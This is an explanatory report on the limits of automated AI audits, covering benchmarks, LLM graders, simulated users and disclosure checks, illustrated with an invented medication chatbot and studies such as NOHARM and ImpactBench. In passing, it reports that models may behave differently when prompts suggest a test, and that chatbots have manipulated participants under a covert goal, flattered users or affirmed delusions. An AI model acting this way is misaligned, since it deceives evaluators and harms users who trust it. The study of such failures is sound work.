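# What automated audits can and cannot show about AI outputs and user outcomes

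## From an AI answer to its effect on a person

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the documents that describe it, against a stated standard. Companies run audits before they release a product, some laws require them, and outsiders run them without the company's help. Groves recounts in *Code & conduct* (2024) that the practice grew out of work by academic and civil society researchers, who probed systems for bias or toxic content, usually without direct access to the software.

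Many of the products that auditors examine run on language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text and reply in ordinary prose. People ask them about their health, money and jobs, so readers of an audit will also want to know how the answers affect the people who receive them. In the conceptual paper *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system can do from how interacting with it affects the user. They argue that existing tests mostly address what the system can do.

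That is especially true of automated audits, which software or a fixed procedure carries out without observing the system's users. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related definition: scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items." This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

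### The tests and their names

In a hypothetical example, users type the name of a medicine and a question into a chatbot, which answers from the text of the medicine's label. One user asks how many paracetamol tablets (acetaminophen in the US) an adult may take in a day, and is already taking a cold remedy that contains the same drug.

A document check is an audit of what a company has written or displayed. An auditor might search the invented chatbot's help pages for a warning about products that share an ingredient. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, such as 500 questions about medicine labels, each paired with the correct dose. Free-text replies rarely match a stored answer word for word, so testers often use an automated grader, which is a language model or program that scores another system's answers. A second model might check whether each reply stays within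 the label's daily maximum. Testers usually reach a model through its API, the programming interface that developers use, so a script can send all 500 questions without anyone opening the app. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person, such as a tired parent who describes a child's fever badly and forgets to mention a second medicine.

A human-subject study collects data from people, normally with their consent and after ethics review. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) summarizes a study in which researchers showed 395 clinic patients five labelled pill bottles and asked how they would take each medicine. A randomized trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the condition. For example, a trial might give half the volunteers the invented chatbot and the other half a printed leaflet,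 then ask everyone to count out a day's tablets.

A study can involve people without being a study of users. Google, for instance, asked experts to judge how accurately its models answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes such raters as measuring instruments, because studies like this one record their judgments of the output, not changes in what the raters can do. A pharmacist who marks the invented chatbot's replies plays the same role.

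### Seven claims

A company that advertises the invented chatbot as a help to patients is making at least seven claims at once:

1. The documents say the right things, including the warning about shared ingredients.
2. The model can answer correctly when someone asks a clear and complete question.
3. The public product, with all that the company has built around the model, does answer correctly.
4. Real users ask questions that draw out the correct answer, which here means mentioning the cold remedy.
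5. They understand the answer, and see that the paracetamol in the cold remedy counts towards the daily limit.
6. They act on it and leave the extra tablets in the packet.
7. They end up better or worse off than they would have been without the product.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it observes | What it would record for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | The documents say the right things | Whether the help pages carry the warning |
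| Benchmark through the API | The model can answer correctly | Share of 500 replies that give the right daily maximum |
| The same questions put to the public app | The public product does answer correctly | Share of right replies in the version people download |
| Logs or recordings of real conversations | Users ask questions that draw out the correct answer | How many users mention the cold remedy |
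| Comprehension test with participants | Users understand the answer | Whether readers can work out how many tablets they may still take |
| Decision experiment with participants | Users act on the answer | The number of tablets people count out |
| Randomized trial with follow-up | Users end up better or worse off | Overdoses and untreated pain, with and without the product |
| Simulated users | None of the claims about people; it yields a prediction about them | What a model playing a patient types and decides |

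Medical imaging researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), Fryback and Thornbury arranged the evidence on six levels: the technical quality of the image, the accuracy of the diagnosis, the effect on the doctor's thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the patient's outcome, and the costs and benefits to society. They argued that success at a lower level is necessary but not sufficient for success at a higher one.

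Research on AI in radiology has clustered near the bottom of that ladder. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 173 products certified for sale in Europe, using data up to March 2023. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence. Of the 421 papers it added to an earlier review, 57% tested diagnostic accuracy, and about 24% examined effects on the doctor's thinking or anything higher on the ladder.

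Each step depends less on the one before it for a chatbot than for a scanner. A model can answer well despite a badly written help page, and a pharmacist can catch a wrong answer before it harms the user. But a good result at one step does not show that the next will go well, because each step adds factors that the earlier test did not include.

Engineering separates the model from the product. The company behind the hypothetical chatbot adds instructions, a look-up of label texts and some filters, and it may rent the model from a provider that runs a compressed version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider.

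Users write their own questions instead of following a script. In a pilot, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tested three applications with a short script of fixed prompts and, separately, with human testers who had a task but could approach it as they chose. NIST converted annotators' judgments of the conversations into risk scores from 0 to 10. On the five questions that annotators answered for both kinds of test, the average score rose from 0.72 under the script to 2.13 with human testers for a travel planner, and from 2.29 to 2.88 for a television guide. For a meal planner it fell from 6.30 to 2.84, perhaps because the script included odd requests, such as one for hamburgers "the more raw, the better." The pilot was small (the television script had three prompts), so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the scripted score was too low for two applications and too high for the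 third, so no standard adjustment would correct it. Users also leave out information, which is one reason participants in an Oxford experiment on medical advice did far worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone.

People can also understand an instruction and still not follow it correctly. In the pill-bottle study that Lin summarizes, patients gave 1,975 descriptions of how they would take a medicine, and raters marked 374, about 19%, as wrong. The researchers also asked patients who had correctly stated the instructions for one medicine to count out a day's pills. Those with low or marginal literacy were less likely to count out the right number. Even correct action may not lead to a good outcome, since a person can take the right dose for two weeks but put off seeing a doctor about the cause of the pain.

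An invented example shows how losses at each step combine. Suppose 1,000 people need the paracetamol answer. The chatbot is right 96% of the time when the question is complete, 75% of users ask a complete question, 80% of those who get the right answer understand it, and 90% of those who understand it act on it. If incomplete questions never produce the right answer, about 518 people do the right thing because of the product (0.96 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 1,000). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would add 16 people. Redesigning the app to ask about other medicines would add 104 if it raised the share of complete questions to 90%. A benchmark containing only complete questions would measure the gain in accuracy but not the effect of the redesign.

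### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

Suppose the company claims that the invented chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose. If the public app recommends one to an auditor, and the auditor confirms the failure, the claim is false, however good the other replies were. Confirmation is necessary because automated graders make mistakes and an old transcript may come from a version the company has since replaced.

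A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 of users' real questions at random and finds no dangerous dose in the replies. If the true rate of dangerous replies is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 replies in 1,000 are dangerous. At 100,000 questions a month, there could still be about 300 dangerous replies. The calculation also assumes that the draw is random and the grader catches every dangerous reply. If the auditor made the questions up, the bound applies only to questions of that kind. NIST makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own items and "generalized accuracy", which concerns similar questions outside the benchmark.

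A passing result can also overstate how well a system does what the audit tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists two ways this can happen: a model may have been trained on the benchmark's contents, and it may behave differently when a prompt's wording suggests a test. Groves notes that a system can also look fair in the laboratory and still lead to discrimination because of how people use it once it is deployed.

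The asymmetry between a pass and a failure depends on how the company words its claim. It is reversed if the claim is that "the model can answer correctly", because repeated success on unseen questions shows the ability, while a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt. It almost disappears if the claim is that "at least 95% of replies are correct", because a pass and a failure are both estimates with a margin of error.

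### Outputs rated harmful and people harmed

A test's scoring rule often measures less than the test's name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. A construct is a quantity of this kind. "Mathematical ability" and "medication safety" are constructs because they have to be inferred from indicators, unlike height, which can be measured with a tape.

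Researchers can check the inference in several ways. A test has content validity if its items cover every important part of the construct. A safety benchmark for the invented chatbot would lack it if no questions covered combined medicines. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those from tests of different things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate with each other no more strongly than either set correlates with scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to think that the benchmarks measure mathematics in particular.

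Designers of automated audits tend to measure whatever a machine can score. A program can easily count how often the invented chatbot writes "ask your pharmacist", but it is hard to find out whether anyone asks. The count then becomes a surrogate measure, which is easy to obtain and used in place of the outcome that matters. Surrogates can be badly misleading. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a health care system that used cost as a surrogate for patients' need, so too few Black patients were enrolled.

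The difference between what a reply says and how it affects a person matters most when the audit is about harm. An automated grader that labels a reply harmful has only classified the text. For example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports pass rates from an automated judge for psychological, physical and social outcomes, but those rates measure what models wrote. A reply that gives a wrong dose may do no harm if the user notices the error and ignores it. Accurate information can also fail users, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the case of a public-service chatbot that gives it in a format that people with disabilities cannot use.

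*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measured both a model's manipulative behaviour and its effect on people. The paper distinguishes process harm, the attempt to get round a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change in belief or behaviour that damages the person's interests. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, some people discussed a policy, financial or health question with a model that had a covert goal, while a control group read information cards. The researchers counted the model's manipulative cues and measured how much participants' beliefs and choices changed, including choices about real money. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so an audit that counted cues would have predicted the effect on people poorly.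 The studies did not observe serious harm, since causing it would have been unethical, and their measure of success includes legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation.

### What automated audits do well

That ethical limit is also one of the best arguments for automated audits. No ethics committee would approve a study in which volunteers followed the invented chatbot's overdose advice, but an auditor can ask it about a toddler's overdose ten thousand times, in forty languages, without putting any child at risk.

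The other advantages are scale, speed and repeatability. A script can put the same questions to twenty models overnight, score them all by one rule, and run again after each update, which makes it good at detecting declines in quality that might otherwise go unnoticed. Models can vary their replies even at settings meant to remove randomness, so careful testers ask each question several times. They also check a sample of the grader's marks against human judgments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends the method particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that it cannot meet every objective.

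For these reasons, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose using different tests for different purposes. Benchmarks of the system alone would screen for basic ability, surrogates such as simulated users would help designers iterate, and tests with real participants would be for systems close to release. Under this scheme, the invented chatbot's developers would benchmark it after every change to its model and have volunteers with pill bottles try it before its public release.

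## What checks of documents and notices establish

A document check is usually the easiest audit to run, because it needs no access to the model and often no permission from the company. The auditor compares what the company has published with a list of what it should have published. Software can do much of the searching, but a person generally has to decide whether a sentence on a website satisfies a requirement.

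### Working through a document check

For the invented chatbot, the auditor starts by listing every statement the company must make. Each entry gives the source of the requirement (a law, an industry code or a promise in the company's own advertising), the place where the statement must appear, and the minimum that would satisfy the requirement. Setting that minimum before searching helps, because an auditor who has spent an hour looking for a warning may accept a vague one. The list also limits what the audit can find. If nobody lists the warning about products that share an ingredient, a company without that warning will pass.

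The auditor then searches the website, the app and the app store listing, and saves a dated copy of each page, because pages can change or disappear. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found this when they collected bias audits of hiring software for *Auditing the Audits*. Some employers and auditors had overwritten an earlier audit by posting a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly, so they had to drop it from their data. A saved page proves that the company had published a statement by a certain day, but not that the statement is true.

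Comparing the documents can expose a false statement without any test of the product. If the help page states that the company deletes chats after 30 days and the privacy policy states that it deletes them after a year, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between the two would be much weaker evidence that they are correct, because someone may have copied one page from the other.

An auditor can also compare some statements with what the product does. If a company promises in its terms of use that its chatbot never gives doses for children under two, the auditor can ask the chatbot for one. One confirmed answer giving a dose would refute the promise, while refusals would be weaker evidence that it is true. An outsider cannot see whether the company deletes chats, because deletion happens on its servers.

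The finished record might look like this, with invented results throughout:

| Required statement | What the auditor found | Comparison with the product | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies come from an AI system | Notice on the first screen | Notice appeared in all 20 new sessions | Present |
| Other products may contain the same ingredient | Warning on a help page, four taps from the chat | Warning appeared in 3 of 20 replies about paracetamol | Present, but rarely where users ask |
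| The company deletes chats after 30 days | 30 days on the help page, a year in the privacy policy | No outside test possible | Contradictory |
| The chatbot gives no doses for children under two | Promise in the terms of use | One dose in 20 attempts | Present and false |
| Date of the latest label update | Nothing on the website, in the app or in the store listing | None | Not found |

The last entry, "not found," needs the most care. It describes the result of a search, so the record should list the places searched. The company has broken a rule only if the statement is actually absent and the rule applies to this product.

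### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies much the same method to companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many chatbots. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses what its main model cost to build. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

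Each company could then respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by nearly 10 points. The initial scores therefore partly reflected what the researchers had found and how they had read it.

For the six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. The agent found more than the researchers did on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to remove.

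The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the two are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training energy in 2024 but not in 2025. According to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

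Companies disclosed little about what happens after release, earning 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact. Even full marks for impact would reveal little about effects on users. Six of the seven impact indicators cover which products, businesses and governments use the model, how many people use those products, and how usage divides between consumers and businesses. The seventh is whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits. The index has no indicator for mental health effects after deployment, although Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI discloses significantly more about them than Anthropic does.

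Companies also earn points for disclosure even when they know little. For several indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. Writer, which sells to businesses, scored 100% on usage data even though it disclosed that it lacks information from its customers about how much they use its models and for what. This disclosure is honest and useful to a buyer comparing suppliers, but it doesn't show how the models affect users.

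### New York's hiring audits

Every company in the index faces the same 100 questions, so a blank usually means the company did not disclose the answer. A blank is harder to interpret when outsiders do not know which companies have to answer, as with hiring software under New York City's Local Law 144.

Since July 2023, a New York City law has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores job applicants, unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from NYC DCWP, the city department that enforces the law.

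The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which Gerchick and colleagues illustrate with 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

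In late 2023, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The study's authors decline to do so, and I think any auditor in their position should follow them. <br>

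## What benchmarks and automated graders establish

A company can publish every notice the law requires and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong medication doses. An auditor has to test the chatbot's answers to detect this, usually with a benchmark. Benchmarking involves choosing a property to measure, writing test items, sampling answers, grading them, and combining the grades into a score. Each step can introduce an error that the score does not reveal.

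### Building and scoring a benchmark

Two auditors of the invented chatbot might build different benchmarks for "medication safety". One may count a reply as safe if it contains no dangerous dose, while the other may also require the chatbot to refer a user with chest pain to a doctor.

Many benchmarks lack a clear, agreed definition of what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks. About 22% of the papers did not define what they measured. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% were contested, because the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible meanings or no clear one.

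Test items are a sample of all the questions an auditor could have asked, and they may not represent those questions well. At least 27% of the benchmarks drew some items from whatever datasets were easy to obtain, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, where the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it would handle larger numbers. Pharmacy exam questions would be a similarly flawed test of the invented chatbot, because they spell the medicine's name correctly and list everything else the patient takes.

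Because sampled replies to the same question vary, careful testers ask each question several times. Asking 500 questions ten times each still covers only 500 questions, and the results describe the version tested, which may differ from the public app.

Some 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which can penalize a correct answer for its wording. It would mark "eight 500 mg tablets" wrong if the stored answer is "4 g". An automated grader can avoid that mistake, but its verdict may still not measure the property of interest. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a grader score 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The grader also judged whether the model had refused or complied, but that verdict explained only 29% of the variation in its sycophancy scores. Many of the prompts sought praise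 and asked for nothing harmful, so there was nothing to refuse. The study is modest, and the five raters who did its human check included the author and three relatives.

Combining the grades can hide a weakness. Suppose 450 of the 500 questions concern a single medicine and 50 concern combinations. A chatbot that gets 99% of the first group right and 60% of the second would score 95% overall. Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. For a score of 90% on 500 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so another chatbot's 92% is weak evidence that it is better. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST has since shown, with 22 AI models and three well-known benchmarks, that a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty can often make the margins more precise.

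The review covers published research, not companies' private tests. Its coding also involved judgment, and second reviewers who read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first reviewers.

### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose the auditor sends the invented chatbot 300 questions and finds no dangerous dose. If the tests are independent, the earlier calculation for 1,000 questions gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup>, or about 1%, when applied to 300. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tests.

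As before, the bound covers only questions like those in the sample, which may not include the misspelled and half-finished ones that users send.

Auditors often enlarge a small set of questions by rewording each one, but the resulting prompts may not be independent. For example, 30 questions in ten wordings each make 300 prompts. If the chatbot always gets all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong, the auditor has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is almost 10%.

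Real results tend to fall between the two extremes. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical benchmark from 100 patient cases and ten altered versions of each. Results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. The usual adjustment for clustered samples divides the 300 prompts by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, or by 1 + 9 × 0.85 = 8.65, leaving the equivalent of about 55 or 35 independent tests and a bound of roughly 5% or 8%.

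The grader's errors also affect what a clean result shows. If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous doses, a clean result from 300 independent tests supports an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of dangerous doses, instead of 1%. A grader that clears 95% of good answers would wrongly flag about 15 out of 300, so "no failures" usually means that a person has checked every flag and dismissed it.

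### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When an audit produces too many flags to check individually, the auditor needs to estimate the failure rate from the grader's verdicts. Suppose the grader flags 300 of the invented chatbot's 3,000 replies, or 10%. Pharmacists have marked a separate set of replies, and on that set the grader catches 80% of the dangerous replies (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the good ones (its specificity).

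The flagged replies are a mixture of real failures and false alarms. If *f* is the true failure rate, then 0.10 = 0.80*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives:

*f* = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7%

| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good replies | 140 | 2,660 | 2,800 |
| Total | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

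Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, and the grader cleared 40 dangerous replies. An auditor who reported the raw 10% would overstate the failure rate by half. For this grader, the two kinds of error cancel out when the chatbot's failure rate is 20%. Above that rate, misses would outnumber false alarms and the raw figure would be too low.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula cannot make an inaccurate grader precise enough to measure rare failures. This grader would flag 5% of the replies from a perfect chatbot. If it flagged 4%, the formula would give a failure rate below zero, so the corrected results cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

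The 80% and 95% are also estimates, so their uncertainty carries over into the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the pharmacists had marked 100 dangerous replies and 100 good ones, the 95% interval around the 6.7% would run from 0 to about 11%. Marking 1,000 good replies instead of 100 would narrow it to between 4.4% and 9.1%. Most replies are good, so a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the result. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, perhaps ten replies of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining marking between the two.

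For a single audit, the pharmacists might do better without the grader. If they marked 1,100 randomly chosen replies from the chatbot and counted the dangerous ones, a result of 6.7% would have an interval of about 5.2% to 8.1%. The grader saves work mainly when the auditor can reuse its error rates for the next version or a rival product.

A grader's error rates may differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on replies from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on replies from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' biology scores with the same error rates could produce a result that confidently favored the less accurate model.

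The same thing could happen with the invented chatbot. Suppose a new version gives dangerous replies 8% of the time, but its mistakes are more plausible and the grader catches only half of them. The grader would flag 0.50 × 8% + 0.05 × 92% = 8.6% of replies. Correcting with the old error rates would give 4.8%, below the old version's 6.7%, so the new version would look safer. Fiedler proposes having people mark some replies from every model in the comparison to check that the grader performs about equally well on each, though this reduces the saving from automated grading.

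### Measuring AI's impact without observing people

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities, aims to measure how AI affects people's psychological, physical and social wellbeing. These effects are harder to define than a dangerous dose.

One argument for testing chatbots with simulated conversations is that researchers usually describe harm to users after it has occurred, whereas developers need to anticipate it. Studies have associated chatbots with over-reliance and emotional dependence, and some chatbots have affirmed users' delusions or responded badly to people in crisis. Simulated conversations also give every model a comparable chance to fail, which a collection of real conversations cannot guarantee. Since harm can build up over several turns, a test of single replies may miss it.

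The project began with 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. A language model turned their criteria into 809 metrics, which the researchers reviewed. Each metric describes a behavior a model should show, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, or one it should avoid, such as undermining users' other relationships. Another model wrote three scenarios per metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Running each of the resulting 4,854 scenarios once with each of ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

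In each conversation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, with a hidden instruction to provoke the failure being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then read the transcript and judged whether the behavior had occurred. Across the ten models tested, the models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for them and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the undesirable behavior in 16.3% of conversations.

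In one case behind such a figure, the simulated user was a university student with a deadline who wanted a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas but, when pressed, wrote the whole essay. A developer could act on that finding, but no real student was involved, so nobody learned less as a result. The inference that a student would learn less rests on other research, and the strength of that research varies by metric. For example, some of the project's outside experts questioned whether a feeling of intimacy with an AI is always harmful.

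The researchers say they measure "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves." They also warn that the failure rates do not estimate how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use, because the scenarios are stress tests. Whether simulated users behave like real ones is a separate problem. The public website is easier to misread because it gives each model an "AI Nutrition Label" with a letter grade for "Overall Impact" (GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B-minus). A label that listed model behaviors would be a fair equivalent to a food label, which lists contents, but "Overall Impact" suggests that somebody measured the effects on users.

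The checks on the grader were more extensive than many benchmarks receive, but they covered only 18 of the suite's 809 metrics. Nineteen outside experts took part, and the grader matched their majority verdict in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. The experts also made 33 assessments of whether the example conversations adequately tested the metric. They answered yes in 20, were unsure in ten and answered no in three. These assessments matter more for construct validity, because a grader can apply a criterion exactly as the experts would even when the conversation is a poor test of what the criterion is supposed to represent.

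The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test, and it ranked second, behind the related model GPT-5.6 Terra, on both desirable and undesirable behaviors. Both models may have behaved better than the others, but a grader can also give higher scores to answers in its own style, and an overall agreement rate of 83.3% does not rule out that bias.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers weight the results. GPT-5.6 Luna avoids undesirable behavior more often than Claude Sonnet 5 (66.3% to 63.6%) when every conversation counts equally, but Claude Sonnet 5 leads (59.3% to 58.5%) when every source benchmark counts equally.

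ImpactBench can still be a useful screening tool. Economides and colleagues defend using such proxy measures before release, when data about real users is unavailable, but they add that evidence about outcomes remains essential for validating the proxies. A company could reasonably use ImpactBench to find out that its model tends to write students' essays and fix that before release, but it could not claim from a better score that students now learn more.

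### Potential harm, as physicians rate it

In the NOHARM benchmark, physicians judge the likely consequences of an answer. Wu and colleagues built 100 cases from real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering the details to protect patients. For each case, they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians independently rated every action on a nine-point scale, based on how far its benefits outweighed its harms and how severe the harm could be.

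Harmful errors in medical advice include errors of commission, such as prescribing a dangerous drug, and errors of omission, such as failing to order a critical test. Across 20 notable language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a benchmark that measured only dangerous advice would have missed most of them. Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models.

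The automated grader does less here than in ImpactBench. It identifies the actions a model's plan recommends and matches them to a list that physicians have already rated, so it does not have to judge what is harmful. It is still strict, and often counts an action as missing when the plan only implies it.

The researchers also tested whether a model could score well by memorizing cases. They had published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. Two models that they deliberately exposed to the published cases did almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed this pattern.

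A potential-harm figure of 24.6% means that in about a quarter of the cases, a patient could have come to severe harm if a doctor had followed the model's plan and done nothing else. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as rates of real clinical events. A doctor might order the missing test anyway. The cases also came from one medical center and were difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist.

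Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study of how doctors use such advice, in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians wrote better plans with AI help than with conventional resources alone, but they often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. Testing the AI alone could not have shown either result. The study still measured only the quality of the written plans, scored on the same list of actions, and no patient received the care they described.

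### Agreement when the experts disagree

Reports on automated graders often give the percentage of cases in which the grader agreed with human raters. This percentage can be misleading when failures are rare. In the example with 3,000 replies, the grader agrees with the pharmacists on 160 dangerous replies and 2,660 good ones, or 94% of the total. A grader that cleared every reply would agree with them on all 2,800 good ones, or 93.3% of the total, but would catch none of the dangerous ones.

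Cohen's kappa measures agreement in a way that allows for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible gain over chance. The useless grader scores 0. The real grader scores about 0.61, because chance alone would produce 84.7% agreement. In ImpactBench, 83.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.667, so the grader did much better than chance.

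Kappa does not show whether the human raters were right, or whether there was a right answer. Panels of four or five experts rated conversations on four of the ImpactBench metrics, marking each conversation as a pass, a borderline case or a fail. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 44.4% of the time on whether the model had supported a learner's own reasoning. Some experts distinguished such support from simply giving step-by-step instructions. Pairs agreed 73.3% of the time on whether the model had corrected a false impression of intimacy.

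When experts disagree about whether a conversation should pass, a majority vote produces a single verdict but does not remove the disagreement. If three experts pass a conversation and two fail it, a grader that fails it is marked wrong, although two experts also failed it. Replacing one expert could reverse the majority, and the same grade would then be marked correct.

Agreement among humans is a useful yardstick for an automated grader. In NOHARM, the kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians and 0.784 between one physician and another, so replacing the grader with another physician would probably not have made the scores more consistent. These figures measure agreement on whether a plan contained a given action, which is a fairly factual matter, and do not show that physicians agree equally well about which actions are harmful. On that question, an action's three ratings counted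 as concordant if they all fell within a three-point range, and 95.5% of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate met this criterion.

A grader can also score consistently and still disagree with other graders. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different models each scored consistently but showed almost no agreement with one another on absolute scores. Getting the same score from one grader three times is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

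The way an auditor collects human ratings can determine which grader looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines items that have more than one defensible rating. When raters have to pick a single option, they and the graders may resolve the ambiguity differently. The grader that performs best on these forced choices can be among the worst when the comparison allows several correct answers. An auditor can account for this by letting pharmacists mark every rating they consider reasonable and by reporting contested replies separately.

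Disagreement among raters also affects the corrected failure rate. The method of Lee and colleagues assumes that the human raters agree or have a fixed rule for settling disputes. The 6.7% for the invented chatbot therefore estimates how often these pharmacists, under their rule, would call a reply dangerous. A reply that two of three pharmacists consider dangerous counts as a failure under a majority vote, but passes if the rule is unanimity, which Wu and colleagues required before they classed a harm as severe. The same chatbot would have a lower failure rate under the unanimity rule.

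## Testing the public product and reading its conversation logs

Auditors usually send their questions through the API, but the public uses an app or a website, where several added layers can change what the user reads. Even if pharmacists agree on every verdict, they may therefore be marking replies that no user would receive.

### Between the model and the app

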